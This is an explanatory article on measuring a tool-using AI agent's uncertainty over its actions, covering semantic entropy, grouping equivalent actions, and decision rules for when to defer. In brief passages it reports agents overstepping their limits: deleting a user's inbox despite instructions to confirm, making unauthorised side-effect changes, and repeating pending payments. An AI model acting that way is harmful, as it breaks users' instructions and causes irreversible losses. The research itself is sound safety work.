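# Measuring an AI agent's uncertainty over its actions and deciding when it should defer

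## The choice between acting, asking and deferring

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a search engine, a file system, a payment service or sometimes a robot. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop of planning, acting, observing and adjusting that continues until the task is done or the agent needs something from a person. Most commands are tool calls, structured text that names a function and gives its arguments, such as a flight search with a route and a date. An action is one such command or one message to the user. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the last action.

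Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, use the everyday example of a flight-booking agent that must decide whether to finalise a reservation or ask more about dates, budget and layovers. Suppose a customer writes on a Wednesday, "Get me to Chicago next Friday, not too expensive." That could mean in two days or in nine. If the agent searches the wrong date, it can search again, but if it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date, it can't get the money back. The payment call would look equally well formed with either date, so before the payment goes through, the system needs to estimate how likely the call is to be what the customer wanted. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, make the same argument for calls that transfer money or delete data.

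Irreversible tool calls are a small share of what agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to classify 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface. It labeled 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents don't always follow written instructions to check first. Goldman (2026) reports that OpenClaw agents deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, despite instructions to pause and ask for confirmation. The same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox without trouble. Cases like this are a reason to want an uncertainty score that the surrounding program can check, regardless of how the model interprets its instructions.

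### Asking, deferring and stopping

An agent in doubt can ask, defer or stop instead of going ahead. Asking means requesting the missing information ("this Friday or the one after?") and then continuing to decide for itself. Deferring means passing the next decision to a helper. The helper can be a person, as when the customer picks one of three itineraries or a travel clerk takes over the booking, or a stronger and more expensive model that chooses the next call in the agent's place. Stopping leaves the task undone, and nobody makes the next decision until someone notices.

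Asking and deferring resolve different kinds of uncertainty. If an agent is unsure which Friday a customer meant, it can ask the customer, whereas deferring to a stronger model wouldn't help. But the customer probably can't say which of two database functions the agent should call. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a clarifying question when the request is ambiguous, and looking up the answer or deferring when the agent is missing a fact. An agent can't choose between these remedies using a single score that combines both kinds of uncertainty.

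Deployed agents already act, ask and defer. Anthropic's researchers had a model sort the reasons why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops mid-task. The most common, at 35%, was to give the user a choice between proposed approaches, which hands over a decision. Clarifying a vague request (13%) and requesting missing passwords or access (12%) count as asking. Seeking approval before an action (11%) is closer to deferring, since the user decides whether the action happens. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration, but the rate of asking doesn't show whether the agent stops at the right moments or asks necessary questions, and Anthropic concedes that it may not.

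Users sometimes stop paying attention to frequent approval requests, as Anthropic notes, and an agent that asks at every step loses most of its usefulness. The usual design therefore gives each proposed action a score and sets a deferral threshold, the value beyond which the agent hands over the decision.

### Where the score comes from

Researchers get uncertainty scores for language models mainly from the probabilities the model assigns to one output, the agreement among several outputs, and the model's stated confidence.

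A language model produces text in tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and assigns a probability to every token it writes. A likelihood score combines these probabilities for one output. For a tool call of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Researchers prefer to use the negative logarithm of the product, here 1.02, because it turns multiplication into addition. Other versions use the average negative logarithm per token (0.34) or that of the least likely token (0.69). The score requires no extra computation from the model, which produces the probabilities anyway. However, every additional token adds to the sum, so a long call looks more doubtful than a short one even if both are right. Averaging reduces this effect, though Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that it has little theoretical justification.

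A system can measure agreement among repeated samples without access to the model's probabilities. It runs the model on the same input several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often each answer appears. If nine of ten proposed flight bookings have the same date, that date's vote share is 0.9. The system can sample an agent's candidate calls without executing any of them, so sampling doesn't book any flights. It does require more computation, since taking ten samples at each of fifty steps means 500 generations for one run.

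Asking the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words, takes the least compute and works with any model that returns text. Lin and colleagues describe systematic overconfidence as the common fault of these reports, with numbers that tend to be high and round. A hybrid method called P(True) involves showing the model its own proposed output, asking whether it is correct, and using the probability the model gives to the token "True" as the score.

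Oh and colleagues find that the known drawback of each source of uncertainty estimates gets worse in agents. Most leading models do not consistently reveal token probabilities, which rules out likelihood scores for the systems that people deploy. Repeated sampling requires too much computation over long runs. Stated confidence lacks a theoretical basis and tends to inflate as the record of the run grows and fills with noisy tool results. But because it is accessible and requires almost no extra computation, they consider a version with a proper theoretical basis a promising direction for research.

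### Entropy and semantic entropy

A set of samples, or a set of probabilities, still has to become one number, and the standard choice is entropy. Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over a list of possibilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the possibilities, p is the probability of each, and ln is the natural logarithm. If one possibility is certain, H is zero. Two equally likely possibilities give an H of 0.69, and ten give 2.30.

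The difficulty is deciding which answers count as different possibilities. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, when this research dealt almost entirely with question answering, and used the example "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the exact wordings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Semantic entropy first adds the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing, which gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, and an entropy of 0.33.

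The method runs in three steps. The system samples a number of answers, typically ten. It then sorts them into equivalence classes, groups whose members count as the same for the purpose at hand; two answers share a class if each one implies the other in the context of the question, and a separate language model makes that judgement for each pair. Finally the system adds up the probabilities within each class c and computes the entropy over classes:

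P(c) = Σ P(s), summed over the answers s in c

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), summed over the classes

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a discrete version of semantic entropy for models whose probabilities are unavailable. It takes P(c), the probability of meaning class c, to be the share of samples in that class. If seven samples have one meaning and three have another, the entropy is 0.61 nats.

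Kuhn and colleagues' method of measuring uncertainty worked because the model's sampled answers varied more in meaning when it was wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they counted an average of 1.89 distinct meanings among ten samples when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

### How researchers judge a score

Three measures recur in this field, and a score can do well on one and badly on another.

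AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose an agent takes five actions, of which three succeed, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two fail, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

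Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 on 100 calls, of which 70 succeed, and 0.6 on another 100, of which 60 succeed. The gap is 0.2 in the first group and zero in the second. The expected calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of calls, which here is 0.1. A well-calibrated score is not necessarily useful. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its calls and reports 0.7 every time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because it gives the same score to calls that succeed and calls that fail. Halving every confidence score leaves the AUROC unchanged but ruins the calibration. An entropy of 0.33 is not a success rate, so an engineer who wants a probability from it has to fit one to past outcomes.

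The risk-coverage curve comes closest to the deferral decision. Coverage is the share of actions that the agent takes on its own, and risk is the share of failures among them. Moving the threshold through the five actions above gives these points:

| Agent acts if confidence is at least | Coverage | Failures among actions taken | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
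| 0.7 | 60% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0 of 2 | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 makes the results worse here, because the agent hands over a good action and still takes a bad one. The curve also weights all failures equally and gives handovers no penalty. Lin and colleagues object that neither is right for an agent in the middle of a run, because some errors are permanent and a handover can leave work half-finished.

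### Interchangeable actions and repeated mistakes

The flight agent from the earlier example might need the customer's record. Half of its samples look the record up by email address and half by booking number, and both calls return the same record. The entropy over calls is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss, so a threshold of 0.5 would send this harmless step to a person. Later, all ten samples pay for a ticket on the wrong Friday. The entropy is then zero, which is below the threshold, so the agent pays without deferring to a person.

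The central difficulty in measuring an agent's doubt is that probability split among interchangeable actions looks like uncertainty, while agreement on a wrong action looks like confidence. Grouping equivalent actions, such as two interchangeable lookups, removes the false alarm but doesn't catch an error the samples share, such as choosing the wrong Friday. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets wrong answers that change with the random seed and does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. An agent that has misread an instruction is likely to make this consistent kind of error, because every sample starts from the same misreading.

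Differences in wording can make a model look uncertain when it isn't, and this false alarm is harder to remove for actions than for sentences. Two different database queries can return the same rows, and two identical calls can return different results if the database has changed in between, so the wording of an action does not determine what it does. A test of whether two actions are the same might compare the form of the calls, their results, or the state in which they leave the world. A test that is too strict will treat equivalent outputs as different and make the model look uncertain. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", and the method put these in separate classes and flagged the answer as unreliable.

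Grouping may never remove a further problem, which is that many steps allow several different actions that are all fine, such as checking the fares first or checking the calendar first. Oh and colleagues call this intrinsic solution multiplicity. They argue that nobody can tell from a high spread alone whether the agent doesn't know the right action or the step has many right actions.

### What changes when a model acts

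In question answering, a model produces one output from one input, and researchers can usually check that output against a reference answer. An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so a mistake at step three becomes part of the input at step four. Small error rates add up even when the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues calculate that an agent with 99% reliability per step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 such steps without an error.

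Tools and users add uncertainty that can't be found by inspecting the model's own probabilities. A search result may be stale, a service may fail, or a customer may change her mind. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They compared the probabilities that the agent's model gave to the customer's messages with those from the model that wrote them. The two distributions differed markedly, so the agent's probabilities are a poor measure of how predictable its user is.

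An agent can also reduce its uncertainty through interaction, which a model answering a single question alone cannot do. High uncertainty at the start of a booking is not a problem if the agent's next step is to ask for the date. Scores that average uncertainty over the whole run don't capture this change. Oh and colleagues plotted the average uncertainty of τ²-bench runs over time and found that, in the telecom tasks, it dropped more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as the agents, the likelihood, entropy and stated-confidence scores predicted success or failure with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. All three were close to guessing in the retail tasks with Kimi-K2.5. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact figures are dated, but the problem with averaging applies whatever the model.

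Measuring AUROC or calibration also requires labels for which actions were right, and these are scarce. In a long task, whether an action was right may depend on what happens later. For example, opening the wrong customer file is an error if the agent edits it, but only a detour if the agent notices and closes it. Of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, four evaluate every turn. Runs can exceed a hundred steps, and a human annotator may need a couple of hours just to understand a task's rules. Most evidence about agents' uncertainty is therefore about whether whole runs succeed, even though the decision to defer is about a single action.

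Even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure is not enough to decide whether an agent should act, ask or defer. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong recipient. The two actions may be equally likely to go wrong, but the agent can close the file, whereas it cannot take back the email. A rule for deferring has to weigh the harm an error would do and the resources the helper would use, along with the estimated chance of failure.

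## When two actions count as the same

Semantic entropy counts two sentences as equivalent if each implies the other. This test works badly for tool calls. Ye and colleagues got substantially worse results when they grouped calls by textual entailment than when they required identical text. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, advise computing entropy over classes of equivalent calls whenever a model can express the same call in many ways. They left this out of their own experiments because their tools were simple to call. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) represents any grouping rule as a function φ from outputs to meanings, where two outputs are in the same class if φ maps them to the same meaning.

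Suppose a user tells a calendar agent, "Move Tuesday's project meeting to Thursday," and the system samples ten candidate actions without executing them. Four call an update function with the meeting's identifier followed by the new date. Three make the same call with the date first. Two delete the meeting and create a new one on Thursday. One moves the meeting to Wednesday. The number of different actions among the ten depends on the level at which the system compares them.

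| Level of equivalence | Two candidates match if | What the system must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | every character is the same | the text of the calls |
| Structural | they name the same functions with the same arguments | the text and the format of each tool's calls |
| Execution-based | they give the same results on the same inputs | the output of both on a set of inputs |
| Outcome-based | they leave the environment in the same state in every respect that matters to the task | the state after each, from the same starting point |
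| Equal value | they serve the goal equally well | the consequences of each and a measure of how good they are |

### Comparing the calls themselves

A system can apply the first two levels before it executes any call. Requiring identical text separates calls that differ only by a space or a quotation mark. For the structural test, a parser turns each call into a syntax tree, which records the function's name and each argument's value but ignores the order of named arguments. This test puts seven of the ten meeting candidates in one class. Ye and colleagues group calls this way, which helped in most of their tests.

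Parsing alone can't settle whether leaving out an optional argument is the same as giving its default value. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, uses a looser test. A call matches a reference call if it has the same name and all of the reference's arguments, even if it also has extra optional ones. That is reasonable for marking an agent's work against a reference, but it isn't an equivalence relation, because two calls can both match the reference without matching each other. An extra argument may also change what the call does, for example by emailing every guest.

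### Running the candidates

Two programs with different structures can do the same thing, and the usual way to find out is to run both. The idea goes back to Hennessy and Milner, who in 1980 called two terms observationally equivalent if they are interchangeable in every observable context. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables*, describe how it entered program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification such as a few examples. The definition there is weaker. As *EcoSearch* (2024) puts it, programs p and p′ are observationally equivalent on the example inputs x₁ to xₙ if

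p(xᵢ) = p′(xᵢ) for every i from 1 to n

A synthesizer that builds large programs out of small ones can discard any program that behaves like one it already has. In the small arithmetic language of *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026), several thousand candidate expressions have only a few dozen distinct behaviours. For instance, x × x and (x × 1) × x give the same answer for any x.

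Replacing "every context" with "every example" also makes some different programs count as the same. Li, Zhou and their co-authors give two programs that both return 7 for the list [1, 2, 4]. One adds up the list. The other starts from zero and, for each element, doubles the running total and adds one, so it returns 7 for any list of three numbers. For [1, 2, 3], the first returns 6 and the second returns 7. If returning 7 for [1, 2, 4] is the whole specification, a synthesizer can keep either program. An agent's situation differs because its program may later process inputs that nobody has tried.

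*Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (Li, Key and Ellis, 2022) applies observational equivalence to programs written by a language model. The system samples many programs for one problem, groups those that pass the same checks, and treats a large group as evidence that its programs are correct. If no program's estimated chance of being correct reaches a threshold, the system returns nothing and leaves the problem to a programmer.

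Comparing actions by running them works well for programs and queries that only read data, since a system can run them on test inputs without harm. It is less reliable for actions that change something. Deleting one meeting and deleting another may both return the same empty reply, so comparing replies would count them as the same action.

### Comparing outcomes

Outcome-based equivalence compares the states that candidate actions leave behind. *RC-GRPO* compares two states directly or through a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, counts a task as solved if the conversation ends in a state equivalent to a target state, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a reference state in all 507 cases of a business-workflow benchmark. The agent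 may look things up in any order and recover from a failed call, but a duplicate record or a change to an unrelated object counts as a difference.

A literal comparison would treat equivalent states as different. A recreated meeting, for example, has a new identifier and creation time. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) therefore compares databases table by table and filters out fields that carry no business meaning. Someone has to choose those fields and can choose wrongly. A meeting's identifier, for instance, matters if a room-booking tool uses it to find the meeting. Some actions also leave no trace in the stored data. The same benchmark's approval tasks change nothing in the databases by design, so the evaluation checks the approval decision itself.

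Checking only the part of the state that the goal mentions is a worse mistake. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examined a task in which agents handle change requests and found 20 cases of damage across three models. In 18 of them, the agent left the request's status unchanged but altered something else, such as the description or the implementation plan. The benchmark checked only the fields named in the goal, so it scored all 18 as successes.

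The system also can't observe an action's outcome before deciding whether to take it. To compare the outcomes of candidate actions beforehand, it needs either a copy of the environment to try them in or a reliable prediction of their effects. An engineer can easily copy a calendar database, for example, but not the guests' inboxes.

### Equal value and bisimulation

Different outcomes can be equally good. If the user had only asked for "later this week", Thursday at ten and Thursday at eleven would produce different calendars but might suit her equally well. Grouping actions by the value of their outcomes would count the two as the same. This would handle steps that have many right actions, a difficulty Oh and colleagues call intrinsic solution multiplicity, but it requires a measure of how good each outcome is.

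Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has such a measure. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′|s, a) that state s′ comes next. The value of a state is the total expected reward from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay.

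Bisimulation is a strict form of equivalence between states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, trace the concept from Milner (1980) and Park (1981) through the probabilistic version of Larsen and Skou (1991) to the version with rewards by Givan, Dean and Greig (2003). Exact bisimulation is fragile, because a tiny change in one estimated probability can put two nearly identical states in different classes. Ferns and colleagues therefore defined a distance between states s and t:

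d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T · W_d(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ]

For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward between the two states to the distance between their probability distributions over next states. The distance between the two states is the largest of these sums. The constants c_R and c_T weight the present against the future, and Ferns and colleagues suggest setting them to 1 − γ and γ. W_d is the Kantorovich or earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other if moving a unit of probability from state u to state v takes effort d(u, v).

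The definition is recursive because the distance d appears on both sides. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) states that an equation of this kind has exactly one solution, and that the distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. One computes d by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. When c_T is 0.9, every distance is within 0.01 of its final value after 44 rounds.

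If the weights are 1 and γ, the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between them, a result from Ferns and colleagues restated in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Bisimilar states therefore have the same optimal value, but so can states that aren't bisimilar, for example when one gives a small reward now and the other a larger one later.

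The formula above compares each action in one state with the action of the same name in the other. An agent choosing between updating a meeting and recreating it has to compare actions with different names. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) describes an extension called lax bisimulation, which compares pairs of a state and an action. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses a distance of the same form:

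d((s, a), (t, b)) = |r(s, a) − r(t, b)| + γ · W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, b))

Setting t equal to s compares two actions in the same state. Suppose updating the meeting and recreating it earn the same immediate reward, since both put it on Thursday. But after the meeting is recreated, one guest has read a cancellation and stays away, which lowers the reward at the next step by 0.5 whatever the agent does. If nothing else differs and γ is 0.9, the distance between the two actions is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The distance is above zero even though the calendars are identical, because the state includes what the guests have read.

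A deployed language-model agent usually has no reward to put into the formula. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) replace the difference in reward with a classifier's judgement of two actions: 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. They imagine two independent runs from the same point and define U as the sum of the expected disagreement at each step, discounted by γ. They prove that if U is below 1/4, one class of actions has a probability of at least 1 − 2U at the current step. If U is 0.1, for example, that probability is at least 80%.

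This measure is recursive, like bisimulation, but unlike bisimulation it isn't tied to value. Abichandani and colleagues note that an agent also looks consistent if it fails the same way every time. The measure also pairs actions by step number, so two runs that make the same two lookups in opposite orders differ at both steps.

### How merging affects entropy

Merging two classes lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. Let the classes have probabilities p and q. They contribute −p ln p − q ln q before the merge and −(p + q) ln(p + q) after it. The difference is

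p ln((p + q)/p) + q ln((p + q)/q)

Both fractions are at least 1, so neither logarithm is negative and the entropy can't rise. It stays the same only if one of the classes has probability zero. Any coarser grouping is a series of such merges, so the result holds for it too.

The ten ways to move the meeting give these figures:

| Grouping | Class sizes | Entropy in nats | Share of the largest class |
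|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 40% |
| Structure | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 70% |
| Final calendar state | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 90% |

With a deferral threshold of 0.5, the agent would defer under the first two groupings and act under the last, although the model and its samples are the same. Lower entropy therefore does not show that a grouping is better. Putting all ten candidates in one class would give an entropy of zero and hide the one that picks Wednesday. Engineers have to judge a new grouping by results, such as whether its scores rank successes above failures more reliably. They also have to set the threshold again when they change the grouping.

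The proof applies only when the new grouping merges whole classes of the old one. Grouping actions by structure instead of text does this, but grouping them by outcome instead of execution result may not. Two deletions that return the same empty reply are in one class when grouped by result but belong in different classes when grouped by outcome, so the entropy can go up.

The last row of the table also holds only if nothing but the calendar matters. Deleting a meeting may send cancellation notices to its guests. Google's *Events* reference for its calendar service lists an argument that controls whether notices of a deletion go to all guests, only to guests who don't use Google Calendar, or to nobody. Google warns that with the older argument this one replaces, some emails may go out even when the caller has turned off notifications. If notices matter to the user, the two delete-and-recreate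 candidates need their own class again. The class sizes then return to 7, 2 and 1, the entropy returns to 0.80, and the agent defers.

### Splitting too finely and merging too coarsely

Splitting too finely causes the worst false alarms for calls that contain free text. If ten sampled email calls send the same message to the same recipient in ten different wordings, both the textual and the structural test put them in ten classes. The entropy is then 2.30, the highest value that ten samples can give, and it would be just as high if the messages contradicted one another. A structural test therefore needs a separate judgement of meaning for arguments such as the body of an email.

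Running the candidates and comparing their results can still misjudge which ones are equivalent. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes correct SQL database queries that fail such a comparison because their columns are in a different order. On a sparse test database, the comparison can also make many different wrong queries appear equivalent because they all return nothing.

Merging actions too coarsely hides differences that would have changed the decision. The hidden difference can be a side effect, as with the cancellation notices, or it can be efficiency. *A Matter of TASTE* notes that comparing final states ignores efficiency, so a run of three calls matches a run of forty. Actions can also differ in reversibility. Moving an email to the trash and deleting it permanently both remove it from the inbox, but the user can undo only the first. Grouping by expected value has the same weakness,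 since an expensive refundable ticket and a cheap non-refundable one may have the same expected value.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents reach the goal with unwanted side effects. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each specifies which changes the user has authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to move a review to 11 a.m., and sending unrequested invitations to guests from outside the company counts as unauthorised. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change. Most of these came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. If actions were grouped only by whether they meet the goal, successful runs with unauthorised changes would be in the same class as those without.

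The benchmark's list of permitted changes suggests a better rule for grouping actions. Two candidates can share a class if they reach the same goal and neither changes anything outside the list. The list has to specify which object the agent may edit, which fields it may change and whether it may notify anyone. The agent's designers have to write a list for each kind of task, which takes work, and they may not foresee every side effect.

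Counting two actions as different when the difference is harmless takes up some of the helper's time. Wrongly counting two actions as the same is worse before a payment or a deletion, because it may let through an action that nobody can reverse. A system therefore has reason to group actions more finely before such steps and more coarsely before lookups.

### Dependence on context and goal

Even a correct judgement that two actions are equivalent holds only for certain situations. For example, an SQL query that selects rows with an identifier above 1 and one that selects those above 2 return the same rows unless the database has a row with identifier 2. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for a database on which two queries give different results. The tool searches only databases up to a chosen size, because no procedure can decide for every pair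 of queries whether they agree on all databases.

Under this check, the measured accuracy of ten systems that turn questions into SQL fell by 11.3% to 14.2% compared with the usual check on a single database. The test used BIRD, a collection of questions with human-written reference queries. When a system's query disagreed with the reference query, the reference was often the wrong one, so the systems' errors explain only part of the drop. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) had earlier found that a single database failed to separate 5% of slightly altered queries from the originals.

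One of the BIRD questions asks how many male patients had tests in certain years, received a particular diagnosis and did not stay in hospital. Two queries for this question both return 2 on the test database, but one counts examinations and the other counts patients. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings defensible, since a manager interested in the hospital's workload would want the first and someone counting sick people would want the second. Whether the queries count as the same also depends on how the agent will use the result. Agreement on today's database is enough if the agent runs the query once, but if it saves the query for a monthly report, the two have to agree on future data as well.

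Names of actions are equally unreliable across situations. Rosas gives walking as an example. A walker sends a command to the right leg when the left leg is on the ground, and to the left leg when the right leg is on the ground. The two commands differ, but both move the free leg forward.

Conversely, the same call can have a different effect when an agent repeats it. A command to delete the first meeting in a list removes a different meeting the second time it runs. A payment call that seems to have failed may still be in progress, so sending it again may charge the customer twice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding by Li (2026) that frontier agents repeated the change in 56% to 74% of cases where the result of a first attempt was still pending or a request had arrived twice. Engineers can reduce such repeats with an idempotency key, a label that lets the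 service recognise a second copy of a request and ignore it.

Samples that a system draws at one step all start from the same state, so it can group them without accounting for differences in state. Those differences matter when the system reuses a judgement later. For example, a user may approve a deletion and tick a box to allow the same command in future. She approved it for the state she could see, and the next identical call may delete something else.

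## What theory says about when to defer

Grouping equivalent actions improves the estimate of an agent's uncertainty, but it doesn't determine how uncertain the agent must be before it should defer. Under decision theory, the agent should defer when the expected loss from acting is greater than the expected loss from deferring.

### A fixed price for abstaining

The oldest rule of this kind is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. A classifier either gives an answer or abstains. A wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and abstaining always costs c. If the classifier's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is 1 − p. The classifier should answer when that is no more than c, in other words when

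p ≥ 1 − c

With c at 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier doesn't need an exact estimate of p. Once p is above 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

If a mistake has a loss of L instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − c/L. Suppose asking a customer to confirm her travel date takes 1 unit of her time and patience, so c = 1. Searching for fares on the wrong date has a loss of 2, so the agent should search without asking if it is at least 50% sure of the date. Buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date has a loss of 100, so the agent should be at least 99% sure before it buys one without asking.

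Chow's rule assumes that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent could similarly use a separate threshold for each kind of tool call.

### When the helper can be wrong too

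A fixed penalty for abstaining doesn't account for helpers being better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor it can defer to is even worse at these cases, the model should decide them itself, even though it is uncertain.

They call their alternative learning to defer. The system learns from past cases whether the model or the helper is likely to do better on a new one. Let x be the case, y the right answer, f(x) the model's answer and m the helper's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it acts, and let c be the cost of asking. The system should minimise the average of

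(1 − r(x)) · loss(f(x), y) + r(x) · (loss(m, y) + c)

If the helper's loss is the same in every case, the last bracket is a constant and the problem reduces to Chow's. Madras and colleagues prove this equivalence.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all mistakes are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the helper is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the helper gets 60% of such cases right. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 would defer these cases, reducing accuracy on them from 70% to 60%.

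The rule extends to more realistic helpers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several helpers, the system should compare the model with whichever helper is most reliable on the case at hand. If a helper charges a fee, the expected reduction in loss must exceed that fee (*A Query Is Not a Commitment*, 2026). A clerk may also become less reliable towards the end of a shift, so *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses the helper's current reliability.

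### Why training can miss the best rule

A system that learns this rule from examples can't easily minimise the number of mistakes directly. That number changes in jumps, so the training procedure has no slope to follow, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes the direct problem as computationally intractable for most types of model. Engineers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the original loss.

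Mozannar and Sontag prove that a natural surrogate, which extends Madras and colleagues' loss to more than two classes, is not consistent. They tested it on images in ten categories, with a simulated helper that recognised some categories perfectly and guessed at the rest. The system learned never to defer. During training, the classifier's loss approached zero while the helper's stayed constant, so acting always seemed to have the lower loss.

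Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the loss is

−ln P(right answer) − ln P(defer), with the second term only if the helper was right

Suppose an answer has probability η of being right and the helper has probability h of being right. When the training loss is at its minimum, the system gives that answer a share of η/(1 + h) and "defer" a share of h/(1 + h). If η is 0.7 and h is 0.6, the shares are 0.44 and 0.38, so the system acts. The best rule also requires acting here, because the answer is more likely to be right than the helper.

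A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate the helper's reliability separately, and compare the two. This method is also consistent, but the classifier can't specialise in the cases the helper finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag describe a helper who is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on both groups may fit neither, although it only needs to fit the smaller one. In 200 such simulated problems, their method beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

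Consistency guarantees little when the model is too simple to represent the best rule. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) therefore develops surrogate losses for which minimizing them also yields an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule if the chosen type of model allows one.

Many agent builders can't retrain the language model. They can train only a router, a small model that decides whether the agent or the helper acts, and they still need examples of the helper's decisions to train it.

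### The value of an intervention

Lin and colleagues define the value of an intervention as the expected utility of intervening minus the expected utility of continuing:

A(h) = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here h is the record of the run so far and U measures how well the task turns out. For a single decision to defer, this becomes

gain = (agent's risk − helper's risk) × loss − cost of asking

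Suppose a travel agent's software can pass either of two decisions to a clerk:

| Decision | Agent's risk | Clerk's risk | Loss from a mistake | Cost of asking | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a hotel | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10 | 1 | −1 |
| Paying for a ticket | 0.10 | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | +7 |

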